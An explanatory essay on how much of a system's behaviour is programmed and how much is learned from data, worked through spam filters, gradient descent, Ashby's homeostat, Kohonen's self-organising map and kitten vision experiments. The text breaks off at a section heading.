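# Systems that learn their functions while running, and the line between learned and built-in behaviour

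## How a program comes by what it does

A computer program turns inputs into outputs. In most software, programmers decide in advance how the program will do this, and it follows those decisions every time it runs. In machine learning, programmers instead write a procedure that adjusts the program in response to data, so the data determine part of what the program does. Spam filters, speech recognisers, the strongest game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots all work this way.

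*Built-in behaviour* is what a system does because its makers specified it, in code, wiring or fixed settings. *Acquired behaviour* is what a system does because of the data it has processed, where different data would have produced different behaviour. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant counted a program as learned if it came about by any means other than explicit programming. He treated pure programming and pure learning as two extremes, and many familiar ways of learning as hybrids of the two. Almost every real system likewise combines built-in and acquired behaviour.

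### A payroll program and a spam filter

A payroll program multiplies an employee's hours by their hourly rate, subtracts tax and pension contributions using rules that a programmer took from the tax code, and prints a payslip. For 160 hours at £20, the gross pay is £3,200, whether the program is on its first run or its ten-thousandth. If the records are right but the payslip is wrong, someone wrote a faulty line of code, and a programmer can find it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act, put ordinary spreadsheets and database queries in this class because they follow fixed rules that people programmed and do not learn at any stage.

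An email filter might count words in 100 messages that its user has sorted, 20 of them spam and 80 legitimate. The word "invoice" appears in 8 of the spam messages (40 per cent) and 2 of the legitimate ones (2.5 per cent), so it is 16 times as common in spam. If the filter starts from even odds, and a new message contains "invoice" and nothing else that points either way, the odds that it is spam are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. A filter with a cut-off of 90 per cent would send the message to the spam folder.

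Then the user takes on freelance work, and 20 more legitimate messages arrive, all with "invoice" in them. The word now appears in 22 of 100 legitimate messages, so the ratio falls from 16 to about 1.8 and the probability to about 65 per cent. An identical message now lands in the inbox, although nobody has changed the code.

*A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes a spam filter of this type, which the programmer Paul Graham built after about six months of writing rules by hand. A rule that tested only for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of his legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more innocent messages. So he instead counted the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. From these counts, his program computes the probability that a message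 containing a given word is spam. For each new message, it combines the fifteen word probabilities furthest from 0.5 and treats the message as spam if the result is above 0.9. He reported that on his own mail the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones.

The filter also learned to use signs that Graham would not have thought to write into rules. The string "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, almost guaranteed that a message was legitimate. This was because of the mail Graham received, and the word would have no effect in most other people's filters.

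Still, Graham wrote a good deal into the filter. He doubled every count from legitimate mail to make wrongly flagged messages rarer. He gave any word not in the filter's data a spam probability of 0.4, reasoning that spam uses all too familiar words. An assumption like that, which favours some answers before any data arrive, is a *prior*. When the "invoice" counts are put through Graham's formula, including the doubling, the probability goes from about 0.89 to about 0.48. The first figure is just under his cut-off, so the word alone would not have sent the message to the spam folder. The factor of two, which Graham chose by trial and error, therefore reverses the first verdict on the same mail.

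### The general form

A short notation covers the filter and nearly everything more elaborate. Write the system's output as

y = f(x; θ)

where x is the input, y is the output, and θ (the Greek letter theta) stands for whatever the system stores and can alter. A second procedure, the *update rule* U, changes what it stores:

θ ← U(θ, x, feedback)

In the filter, x is a message and y is the verdict. The function f splits the message into words, looks each one up, combines the probabilities and applies the cut-off. θ is the table of counts. U adds the words of a sorted message to the spam or legitimate column. The feedback comes from the user. Graham proposed two delete buttons, an ordinary one and one for spam, so that users would label their mail as they cleared the inbox.

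The built-in part consists of f, U, the starting value of θ and the measure used as feedback, and every later value of θ is acquired. So f and U are as fixed as the payroll program. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used a version of this point to argue against the idea of a self-organising machine. The function in force still changes while f and U stay fixed. The programmer supplies a family of possible filters, one for every possible table of counts, and the mail determines which one is running today.

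More mail can't remove the family's limits. In Graham's data the word "offers" had a spam probability of 0.96. He guessed that if he counted word pairs, "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", would score 0.1 or less. But his f looks up single words, so a million more messages would improve its figure for "offers", but somebody would have to rewrite f before it could distinguish the two uses.

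An earlier filter suggests that programmers can build more into a program without leaving less for the data to do. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) trained a word-based filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. With words alone, it caught 94.3 per cent of the junk, and 97.1 per cent of what it flagged was junk. They then added about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other features, such as the time of sending and whether the sender's address ended in .edu. Most of those 20 came from one short brainstorming meeting. The filter now caught 98.3 per cent of the junk, and everything it flagged was junk. The gain came from adding features by hand and then learning from the data how much each one should count. The test set is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

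### Writing, training and operation

Part of a system's behaviour can become fixed at each of three stages. The first is when people write the code. The second is *training* before release, when the developers run the update rule on data they have collected. The third is operation, when the system is in real use. Below, *run time* means this third stage unless training is named.

The two spam filters differ in whether they keep learning while in use. To test their filter in realistic conditions, Sahami and colleagues trained it on 2,593 messages from one user's previous year, then applied it to the 222 messages that reached the same user in the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and flagged three legitimate ones, two news stories and a piece of spam that somebody had forwarded. All the learning came before that week. Graham's design keeps learning for as long as the user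 keeps pressing delete. The Coding Horror blog post *Some Plan(s) for Spam* includes one user's account of POPFile, another filter that uses this statistical method: 95 per cent accuracy within a day, 97 per cent within a week and nearly 99 per cent after two months. This is an anecdote from a single server, but it is plausible, because the filter should become more accurate as its table of counts grows.

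The European Commission reads the AI Act's definition of an AI system as covering the same two periods, a building phase and a use phase. Under the definition, a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness means self-learning that changes the system's behaviour during use, so that the same input can later give a different result. The word "may" makes this optional, so a system that did all its learning in the building phase is still an AI system in law.

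Most systems now called AI are *neural networks*, programs whose f consists of many layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The weights make up θ.

The usual update rule is *gradient descent*, and a network with a single weight is enough to show it. Let the output be w times the input, with w starting at 0.5. The training example has input 2 and correct answer 3. The network gives 1, so it is off by 2, and the squared error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error with respect to w, which here is −8: raising w a little would lower the error. The rule moves w against the slope by a small fixed fraction of it, say 0.05:

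w ← 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9

With the weight now at 0.9, the program outputs 1.8 against a target of 3, so the squared error is 1.44. Another training step raises the output to 2.28. Training a large language model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way, using an enormous quantity of text. People chose the layers, the error measure, the step size of 0.05 and the training examples, but the weight of 0.9 came from training.

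In that example the feedback was a correct answer, which is *supervised learning*. Often there is no correct answer to give. Nobody can list the right voltage for every motor in a robot arm at every instant, but it is easy to see whether the arm has picked up the cup. In *reinforcement learning* the system acts and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the action, and the update rule shifts the weights towards actions that scored well. The system learns its behaviour by trial and error, but whoever defines the reward decides what counts as success, and a badly chosen reward will train the wrong behaviour just as efficiently.

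When training ends, the developers can stop running U and leave the weights as they are, which gives a *frozen model*. A saved copy of the weights is a *checkpoint*, which the developers can test, release and return to if a later version is worse. A frozen model acquired nearly all of its behaviour from data but acquires nothing further in its weights. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls such a system "learned" and one that continues to learn "learning".

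### Databases, and why the line is a matter of degree

One objection is that the payroll program's output also depends on its data. If someone raises an employee's hourly rate in the records, the next payslip changes even though the code hasn't, which is what seemed striking about the spam filter.

Popular definitions of learning do not help much in separating learned from built-in behaviour. Herbert Simon's 1983 definition, quoted in Maclin's course notes *Machine Learning*, requires changes that let a system do the same task more effectively next time. Riddle (1999), also in course notes, points out that such a broad definition includes a database whose users update its entries, because the updates make it better at answering queries. The encyclopedia article *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) does count database systems as learning systems and places them at one end of a spectrum. Moving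 along that spectrum, databases alter assertions, adaptive controllers alter the parameters of an equation, and programs that form concepts alter whole structures.

In a two-paragraph blog post, *AI vs traditional programming, automatic programming* (2015), Robert Jones groups databases with accounting and inventory programs as software that has all or most of its functions built in before run time. He writes that other programs can acquire some of their functions during the run, without human intervention, and that these functions can come with the input data, which includes any scores of the program's own performance. His examples are self-organising systems, neural networks and his own program, Asa H. He calls the difference "a matter of degree" and compares it to heredity and environment in humans.

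Jones is right that the distinction is a matter of degree, as the disagreement over databases illustrates. But his split between before and during the run is too coarse, because a frozen neural network acquired its behaviour from data before anyone put it to use. "Without human intervention" also overstates the program's independence, since users press the delete-as-spam button.

The payroll records and the word counts differ in how much of the program's output each piece of data affects. Changing one employee's rate changes that employee's payslips. Marking one message as spam can shift the verdict, usually by very little, on every future message that shares a word with it. The pay rate is a *stored fact*, which the program uses when a query concerns that entry, while the updated word counts are a *changed procedure*, because the program now treats inputs in general differently. Yet the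 word counts are also stored facts about old mail, and an ordinary database query could find what share of a user's spam contains "invoice". The filter is a learner only because f applies the answer to new messages.

Reach alone is not quite enough to distinguish learning from programming. Many payroll programs read their tax bands from a file, and changing one band alters everybody's pay, including that of future employees. By the test of reach, the procedure has changed. But an official chose the new figure and could say in advance how it would affect any payslip, so the change looks much more like programming done through a data file. In his theory, Valiant had to prevent a teacher from programming the learner in the same way, so the learner receives examples at random. If the teacher could choose their order and repeat them at will, two different examples would be enough to serve as a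 binary code, and the teacher could spell out the entire program.

Learned and built-in behaviour differ by degree in at least two ways, namely how widely a piece of data affects later behaviour and how far a person selected that effect. Employee records have a narrow effect. Tax bands have a wide effect, and a person selected every one. Word counts and network weights also have a wide effect, but nobody selected their values. A program that uses last week's average temperature as its forecast for tomorrow falls in between. Its forecast depends entirely on data, and the European Commission acknowledges that such a system may technically count as machine learning, but leaves it outside the legal definition because a basic statistical rule can match its performance. A law has to draw a line somewhere, but this line does not separate two distinct kinds of program.

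### Five questions for any such system

Since "does it learn?" has no clean answer, it is more useful to ask:

1. What did people write?
2. What did the system acquire from data?
3. When did it acquire that: in training, or in operation?
4. Where does the acquired part sit: in a table, in weights, somewhere else?
5. Who can predict or check it?

The last question depends heavily on the other four. An auditor with the tax rules can check a payroll program line by line. Graham's filter was easy to inspect, since he could open his table and read that "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97, but its behaviour was hard to predict from the code. A spammer with a complete copy of the program would still not know what would get through to a particular user, because much of what determines this is in that user's own database. Graham counted this as an advantage. A neural network is harder both to inspect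 and to predict. Anyone with the file can print the weights but will learn very little from them, so testers have to try inputs and look at the outputs instead. Their findings apply to the weights they tested, and may not hold later if the system keeps learning in operation.

We can sometimes predict how good the learned part of a program will be without knowing what it will be. Valiant illustrates this with random draws from an urn that holds S kinds of marble in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, the kinds drawn account for all but a fraction 1/h of the urn, with a probability of failure below 1/h. With ten kinds and h = 100, about 2,900 draws give 99 per cent coverage with better than 99 per cent probability. Nobody can predict which kinds will be missing, only that they will probably be rare. However, the guarantee covers only later draws from the same urn. The user who took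 on freelance work began to receive a different mix of mail, so a filter frozen the week before would have kept sending the invoices to the spam folder.

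## Two early self-organising machines: Ashby's homeostat and Kohonen's map

Robert Jones's list of programs that acquire some of their functions while running starts with self-organising systems. The parts of a *self-organising system* settle into an ordered arrangement through their own interactions and their inputs, without an outside plan for it. For example, people walking both ways along a crowded pavement often fall into lanes that nobody has marked out.

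The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built one of the first self-organising machines, the homeostat, in 1948. The Finnish professor Teuvo Kohonen published a very different one, the self-organising map, in 1982. Both are small enough to work through by hand, and neither needs anyone to supply correct answers, whereas Graham's spam filter relied on users to label their mail. Yet Ashby later argued that no machine can organise itself, and his argument applies to both of these machines.

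### The problem Ashby wanted to solve

Ashby's standard example in *Design for a Brain* (1952) is a kitten that meets a fire. The first time, it may walk almost into the flames, or spit or dab a paw at them. Later it sits where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby thought a reflex such as coughing was fairly easy to explain, because genes specify the mechanism and natural selection has removed the versions that failed. But genes do not specify in detail how a kitten treats a fire. Ashby wanted to know what sort of machine could change its behaviour like this, and why the change would usually be for the better.

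Ashby could not give each part of the machine the correct behaviour in advance, because whether a part's behaviour is correct depends on what the other parts are doing. A train driver bends an elbow to close the throttle, but if he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. Moving the tongue forward is fine while the teeth are parting but a mistake while they are closing. A property is *emergent* if a whole has it because of how its parts interact and no part has it alone. *Emergence* is the appearance of such properties. Some writers reserve the word for properties that nobody could have predicted from the parts, but the weaker sense is enough for both machines here.

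Ashby treated good behaviour as stability. An animal stays alive as long as certain quantities, such as its temperature, stay within limits. So a machine must be able to detect when a quantity is leaving its limits, and then try alternative internal connections until the quantity stays within them. He called such a system *ultrastable*, and he built the homeostat to check that his reasoning worked in a real machine.

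### How the homeostat works

TIME's *The Thinking Machine* described the homeostat as a "modest black contraption" that looked like four storage batteries set in a square. Each of the four units carries a magnet on a pivot, which swings like a compass needle. When a needle is off centre, its unit sends out a current roughly proportional to the angle. The current goes to the other three units and pushes their needles, and it can also feed back to the unit's own needle. If x₁ to x₄ are the four angles, the push on the first needle is roughly

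push on needle 1 = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄

and the other three needles have equations of the same form with values of their own. Each a is a setting in the wiring. Its sign determines which way the current pushes, and its size determines how hard. With some sets of values, the needles return to the centre after a nudge. With others, the nudge produces currents that push the needles further out, and they swing away faster and faster, which Ashby called a runaway.

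At first, an operator had to set these values by hand. Ashby then added a stepping switch to each unit. Each of the switch's 25 positions connects a different set of components and so gives different values of a. When a unit's needle swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the switch moves to its next position. It keeps moving, one position at a time, until the needle comes back, and then stays where it is.

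Ashby took the homeostat's component values from a published table of random numbers and wired them in once. After that, a switch moves to the next position each time, so the machine doesn't quite pick new settings at random, though accounts often say it does. Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, the figure in Ashby's own text.

### A disturbance and a recovery

The clearest of Ashby's recorded runs used three of the four units, connected in a ring so that needle 1 acted on needle 2, needle 2 on needle 3, and needle 3 on needle 1. The operator set the link from 2 to 3 by hand, and a stepping switch controlled the link from 1 to 2. The link from 3 to 1 was permanent and pushed needle 1 in the opposite direction to needle 3's movement.

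At the start, the operator forced needle 1 down. Needle 2 followed it down, and needle 3 followed needle 2. Because of the reversed link, needle 3 then pushed needle 1 back up, so the ring was stable. Next, the operator reversed the link from 2 to 3. Now, when needle 1 moved down, needle 2 moved down and needle 3 moved up, which pushed needle 1 further down. The needles kept moving in these directions until they passed the limit, and the switch began to step. It stopped at a position that reversed the link from 1 to 2. When the operator forced needle 1 down again, it came back.

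| Stage | Needle 2 follows 1? | Needle 3 follows 2? | Needle 1 follows 3? | Effect of forcing needle 1 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Yes | Yes | No, it goes the other way | The ring pushes it back up |
| After the operator reverses one link | Yes | No | No | The ring pushes it further down |
| After the switch has stepped | No | No | No | The ring pushes it back up |

An odd number of reversed links makes the ring oppose a nudge, while an even number makes it amplify one. The operator had raised the number from one to two, and the switch then raised it to three. The switch stops because the needle is back within its limits, and with these links that can only happen once a second reversal has made up for the operator's. No component counts the reversed links or detects which one the operator touched.

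Recovery can be quick or slow. In a run with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection twice. The first time, the next switch position happened to be suitable. The second time, three positions in a row gave runaways and the fourth was stable.

Ashby also tested the machine with complications he had not thought of while designing it. In one test, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. This made a stable arrangement of three units unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new settings depended on it.

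### What the homeostat acquires

Ashby specified the units, the connections between them, the 45-degree limit, the stepping rule and the component values at each switch position. The machine acquires only four switch positions, each a whole number from 1 to 25. It acquires them entirely while running, and anyone can read them off the switches. They have 390,625 possible combinations, fewer than 2 to the power 19, so they hold less than 19 bits of information.

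The random-number table complicates the split between built-in and acquired behaviour because it shows that a machine's makers can build something in without selecting its effects. Ashby wired in the component values before the machine ran, so they are built in, but he did not choose any of them for what it would do. The programmer of a payroll system knows why each rule is there, whereas Ashby could have said only that a particular component's value came from the table.

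Despite the randomness at the start, the running machine is predictable in principle. Ashby pointed out that the four needle angles and the four switch positions together determine everything it does next. Someone who could see only the needles might watch the machine respond to a nudge in one way all morning and in the opposite way all afternoon, with nothing in the needles to account for the difference. Ashby used this to settle a dispute between people who held that organisms are strictly determinate and people who held that they can change spontaneously. He argued that both could be right if the first group was talking about all the variables and the second only about the ones they could see.

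Ashby found the same pattern in animals. He quoted the biologist H. S. Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine particles at one, it bent aside, then briefly reversed the water current carrying them in, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. It kept changing its response until the irritation stopped. The resemblance to the homeostat suggests that trial and error could be enough to produce such behaviour. Ashby made the stronger claim that an organism which adapts must be ultrastable. But his proof assumes that the organism adapts by trial and error, which is much of what a sceptic would question.

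An animal can also do things that the homeostat can't. The homeostat keeps no record of settings that worked before. If the operator puts on the glass fibre, takes it off and puts it on again, the switches have to go through their positions again each time. Unlike in gradient descent, one trial doesn't guide the next. Ashby himself defined trial and error as a process in which each new trial is "only different" from the last, and no better.

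Blind search becomes very slow as a machine grows. Ashby wrote that an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, while an ultrastable one needs only about six items of specification. This saves the designer work, but the machine may then take impossibly long to become stable. If each unit has an even chance of landing on a suitable setting, and all of them must be suitable at once, four units would need 16 trials on average. A hundred units would need about 10³⁰, which at one trial a second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

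Ashby knew about this weakness and spent three chapters on what the principle fails to do in systems without "part-functions", his name for variables that stay constant for stretches of time. While some variables stay constant, parts of the system are cut off from one another and can settle separately. In the example above, a hundred units that settled one after another would need only about 200 trials.

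Ashby speculated about a homeostat on wheels that would seek out bright light. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* reports simulations in which the classic design kept a mobile robot within range of a lamp, and describes a physical version.

### Turing's unorganised machines

Also in 1948, Alan Turing proposed something similar in a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, which stayed unpublished for about twenty years. He described "unorganised machines", networks with largely random connections that a teacher could train to do particular tasks. He suggested that an infant's cortex is a machine of this sort.

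Turing's simplest unorganised machine, the A-type, was a random network of NAND gates, small logic circuits that output 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. In the B-type, each connection had an extra circuit that could let the signal through or block it. A teacher could set these circuits from outside, which Turing described as "mimicking education". He also suggested finding good settings by "genetical search", an early form of the genetic algorithm.

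Ashby built the homeostat's standard of success, the 45-degree limit, into its wiring, so the machine can settle without a teacher. A B-type network has no such limit, so somebody has to judge whether its behaviour is right.

Turing wrote to Ashby in 1946 about the ACE, the computer he was then designing. He said that although the brain may work by growing new connections between its cells, the ACE could model this without any change to its construction, by changing "only the remembered data". Nearly all later learning systems, including Kohonen's map, work this way.

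### Kohonen's map, step by step

A self-organising map takes items that are each described by many numbers and arranges them on a grid, usually a flat one, so that similar items end up near each other. A bank might use it to group firms by their financial ratios. The method grew out of 1970s models of how cells in the visual cortex come to be arranged by what they respond to.

The map consists of units at fixed places on the grid. Each unit stores a list of weights, one for each number in the input, so its weights describe one possible input. A map of colours, for instance, might have 100 units on a 10-by-10 grid, each with three weights for amounts of red, green and blue. The 300 weights usually start at small random values. Training then repeats the same steps many times:

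1. Take an input x from the data.
2. Find the unit whose weights are nearest to x. This is the winner.
3. Move the weights of the winner, and to a lesser extent those of its neighbours on the grid, towards x.

The formula for the third step is

w ← w + αh(x − w)

Here w is a unit's weight, and α (alpha) is the *learning rate*, the fraction of the distance to the input that the winner moves. The number h is 1 for the winner and falls towards 0 for units further from it along the grid.

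The smallest useful example has one number per input and three units in a row, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Let the input be 0.9 and α be 0.5. Set h to 1 for the winner, 0.5 for the next unit and 0 for the one beyond. The distances from the input are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, so the third unit wins, and the new weights are:

- third unit: 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.75
- second unit: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6
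- first unit: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.2

The row now reads 0.2, 0.6 and 0.75. It has spread towards the part of the range where an input has just arrived.

These units were already in ascending order, but the map can also produce that order. If the same row starts at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the first two units are out of order. An input of 0.9 moves the third unit to 0.75 and the second to 0.375. A second input of 0.9 moves the third to 0.825 and the second to about 0.506. The row is now 0.5, 0.506 and 0.825, in ascending order. The formula contains no instruction to sort. The second unit overtook the first only because it sits next to the winner on the grid. If h were 0 for every unit except the winner, only the third unit would have moved, and the first two would still be out of order.

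The formula contains only the input and the weights, with no term for error or reward. This is *unsupervised learning*, in which a system finds regularities in data without anyone marking answers as right or wrong. People interpret the grid afterwards. If one corner responds to firms close to bankruptcy, for example, an analyst has to notice this and label the corner.

### What the designer fixes and what the data supply

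The designer chooses the number of units and the shape of the grid before any data arrive. One variant, the growing self-organising map, starts with about four units and adds more at the edges, but the designer still sets how readily it grows. The designer also writes two schedules, which shrink the learning rate and the neighbourhood during training. Early on, each input moves a large part of the grid towards it, which sets the overall layout. Later inputs move only the winner and perhaps a neighbour or two, which adjusts the detail. If the neighbourhood shrinks too soon, the map can stay twisted permanently.

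The choice of distance measure strongly affects the map, though it is easy to overlook. Suppose a shop maps its customers by age in years and income in pounds, using ordinary straight-line distance. Two people aged 25 and 65 with equal incomes are 40 apart, while two 25-year-olds with incomes of £30,000 and £30,100 are 100 apart. The map will therefore arrange customers almost entirely by income. If the shop enters the same incomes in thousands of pounds and uses the same formula, the second distance falls from 100 to 0.1, and age will count for much more.

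The data determine where the weights end up and which kinds of item become neighbours. More units settle where the data are dense. Chance also plays a part, as it did in the homeostat. A row of units can sort itself in ascending or descending order, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the inputs. Two analysts with the same data can therefore get mirror-image maps. Some practitioners avoid this by calculating the starting weights from the main directions of variation in the data. That makes the result reproducible, but a comparison on one-dimensional maps found that it does not always give a better map than a random start.

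The two machines also differ in when they learn. A homeostat has no training stage and responds to new disturbances for as long as it is switched on. A Kohonen map is normally trained first and is then frozen, after which it only finds the nearest unit for each new item. Even if the update rule were left running, the map would hardly change, because by then the schedule has brought the learning rate close to zero.

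### What mathematicians have proved about the map

The theory is well developed for a single row of units with one-number inputs. Once the row is in order, no later input can put it out of order. Each unit moves only part of the way to the input, so none crosses it. Among units on the same side of the input, the nearer ones move at least as large a fraction of their distance to it, so they stay nearer.

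Proving that the row will become ordered in the first place is harder. The mathematicians Marie Cottrell and Jean-Claude Fort did so in 1987 for inputs drawn evenly at random from an interval, with the winner and its immediate neighbours moving together. They showed that the row becomes ordered with probability 1, and that if the learning rate then falls at a suitable pace, the weights settle to fixed values. Later proofs cover less evenly distributed inputs.

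Nobody has a general proof that the map becomes ordered in the case most people use, a two-dimensional grid with many numbers per input. This is partly because order is hard to define there. A row of units is in order if its weights rise or fall from one end to the other, but there is no equally simple test for a sheet of units in a space of fifty dimensions.

The usual argument for gradient descent, that each small step lowers some measure of error, does not apply either. Kohonen did not derive his formula from such a measure, and in 1992 Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten showed that for continuous data the formula does not perform gradient descent on any single measure. Other researchers have since changed how the map picks its winner to get a rule that does. Users of the original rule have to judge a map by its results, for example by training it from several starting points and comparing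 the outcomes. There is a lot of practical evidence that the original rule usually works, but this is a weaker guarantee than the one for a single row.

### Ashby's argument that no machine organises itself

Ashby (1947), in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, began by noting that many people denied that a machine could be self-organising, meaning both determinate and able to change its internal organisation spontaneously. He thought the nervous system was both. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he concluded that, strictly speaking, no machine is self-organising.

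Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* sets out the later argument. Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule, f, that takes a system's present state to its next state. A machine that organises itself must at least change f, and there seem to be two ways this could happen.

In the first case, f changes because of the machine's own state. For example, a counter might add 1 at each tick until it reaches 10, then subtract 1, then add 1 again, and keep alternating. It follows one rule throughout, "add 1 below 10, otherwise subtract 1", even though it could be described as switching between an adding rule and a subtracting rule. Whenever a change in f depends on the state, we can write a fuller, fixed rule that includes the change.

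In the second case, f changes because of something outside the machine, such as a signal or a person. The organisation then changes, but the machine has not changed it by itself. If we redraw the boundary to include the source of the signal, we get a larger machine with a fixed rule of its own, which is the first case again.

Graham Berrisford's *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby's conclusion that "no machine can be self-organizing" in the sense of changing from a bad way of behaving to a good one. A machine S can appear self-organising only when it is coupled to a second machine. S can then be self-organising within the whole that the two machines form.

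Even a program that rewrites its own code runs on a processor that follows a fixed set of instructions. The code is part of the data the processor reads and writes, so, as in Turing's letter, only the remembered data change.

The homeostat fits Ashby's 1962 argument. Its four needles and their switches together make up eight variables, which follow one rule that never changes. If we count only the needles as the machine, its rule changes every time a switch steps, and the switches are a second machine coupled to it. Ashby had already made this point about the eight variables in 1952, so his 1962 conclusion did not contradict his earlier observations. In 1947 he was describing how the organisation of some of the variables can appear to change, while his 1962 conclusion was about the whole system.

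Kohonen's map mostly illustrates the other branch. Its weights start at random values and change only when an input arrives from outside. The rule for picking the winner and moving the weights never changes, and even the shrinking neighbourhood follows a schedule written in advance. So the map is not self-organising in Ashby's strict sense either.

### Whether the looser sense is still useful

Ashby's argument is sound, but it applies to everything that follows a fixed rule. If brains obey the laws of physics, then a brain and its surroundings together follow a fixed rule, so a kitten does not organise itself any more than a homeostat does. A definition that nothing can satisfy is no use for telling systems apart. Shalizi makes a milder version of the same objection, that this is not what most people mean by self-organisation.

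Others tried to give the word a meaning that some systems could satisfy. Pask (1961), in *The Cybernetics of Evolutionary Processes and of Self Organising Systems*, took over a definition from the cyberneticist Heinz von Förster, who measured organisation as

redundancy = 1 − (variety of behaviour ÷ maximum possible variety)

and called a system self-organising while its redundancy is rising. Take one of the homeostat's switches, and measure variety in bits from how often it is in each position. While it steps evenly through all 25 positions, its variety is at the maximum of about 4.6 bits and its redundancy is 0. Once it has stopped for good, its variety is 0 and its redundancy is 1. So by this measure the switch becomes organised.

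Redundancy can also rise because the maximum goes up, as when a growing organism adds new cells. Pask argued that if we fix the maximum, the definition covers only a narrow class of systems, and if we let the maximum change, we are no longer talking about the same system. He called a self-organising system in the strict sense impossible, but he kept the idea because it seemed a natural description of how organisms develop. In a 1961 handout that Principia Cybernetica Web quotes, Ashby accepted only the narrower version, in which the variety of behaviour falls while the maximum stays fixed.

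The measure is also too easy to satisfy. A pendulum that swings to a stop loses variety, but few people would call it self-organising. Ashby partly accepted such a broad view. The same site quotes him as saying that every machine performs an act of selection as it goes to equilibrium. Shalizi thinks Ashby overstated how general this is, since some chaotic systems without friction never settle.

Von Förster also questioned where the "self" ends. He argued in 1960 that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*. The homeostat illustrates this, since the settings it reached were stable only in combination with the glass fibre. Similarly, a Kohonen map's layout suits the data that trained it and may suit other data badly.

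People kept using the word despite these difficulties. Shalizi's notebook page *self organization* reports a search of dissertation abstracts for the word and its variants, which found four matches before 1970, 17 from 1971 to 1980, 126 in the next decade and 593 in the decade after that. The word evidently met a need that Ashby's strict sense did not, though its popularity does not show that it is clear, and Shalizi finds many of these uses distressing.

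Ashby's own book gives the best defence of the looser sense by comparing the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. Both follow fixed rules, and both will level the plane after a gust if they are connected correctly. If a mechanic connects the ailerons, the wing flaps that control roll, the wrong way round, the automatic pilot will respond to a small roll by increasing it until the plane crashes. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but when the roll reached its limit, the switches would begin to step. At the first suitable position, the homeostat would start to level the plane, and it would then handle later gusts normally.

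Ashby's strict sense puts these two devices in the same class, although only one of them can recover from the mechanic's mistake. The looser sense separates them. The homeostat would still not be a good pilot, because each unsuitable position would leave the plane rolling a little longer, and in the single-unit run the machine went through three before reaching one that worked.

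## Nature and nurture in the visual system, and what the comparison with software shows

Robert Jones compared the mix of built-in and acquired functions in a program to heredity and environment in humans. Biologists have closely studied how heredity and environment shape the eyesight of young animals, because they can control nearly everything an animal sees from birth and then record from single brain cells to find out what changed.

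Signals from the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, pass through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the visual cortex. Cells there differ in how strongly they respond to each eye, a property called *ocular dominance*. Many also respond best to a line at a particular angle, which is called *orientation selectivity*.

### Kittens with one eye closed

In 1963, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported sewing one of a newborn kitten's eyes shut just before it would have opened, and leaving it shut for about three months. After they reopened it, the kitten could barely see with that eye. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, which compares such experiments with a computer model, cites their finding that 1 of 84 cortical cells responded to the reopened eye. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent respond to both eyes.

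Age made a large difference. Hubel and Wiesel found no shift when they kept an adult cat's eye closed for a year, according to *Brief localised monocular deprivation in adults alters binocular rivalry predominance retinotopically*. A *critical period* is a stretch of early life in which experience has such strong effects. Kohonen's map has something similar because its learning rate shrinks on a schedule, but the designer sets that schedule.

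Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the two eyes compete for cortical cells, so what a closed eye loses depends on what the other eye is doing. If connections withered only from disuse, closing both eyes should do at least as much damage as closing one. But *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* recounts that in kittens with both eyes closed from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both eyes. When Hubel and Wiesel instead covered the two eyes in turn, so that they never worked together, nearly every cell ended up responding to only one eye.

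Researchers long believed that the critical period began about a week after the eyes open, because closing an eye before then did not change the ocular dominance scores. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* calls this a mistake. Early closure of the eye on the opposite side of the head from the cortex being studied keeps responses to the open eye from strengthening as they should. This damage does not show up in the score, because the score compares the two eyes and the balance between them stays much as it was in the immature animal.

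Researchers also disagree about how much the experiment shows about the cortex. *Against cortical reorganisation* stresses that ocular dominance is a matter of degree even in normal cats. On that view, closing an eye changes the balance between inputs the cells already had but gives them no new function.

### Kittens reared among stripes

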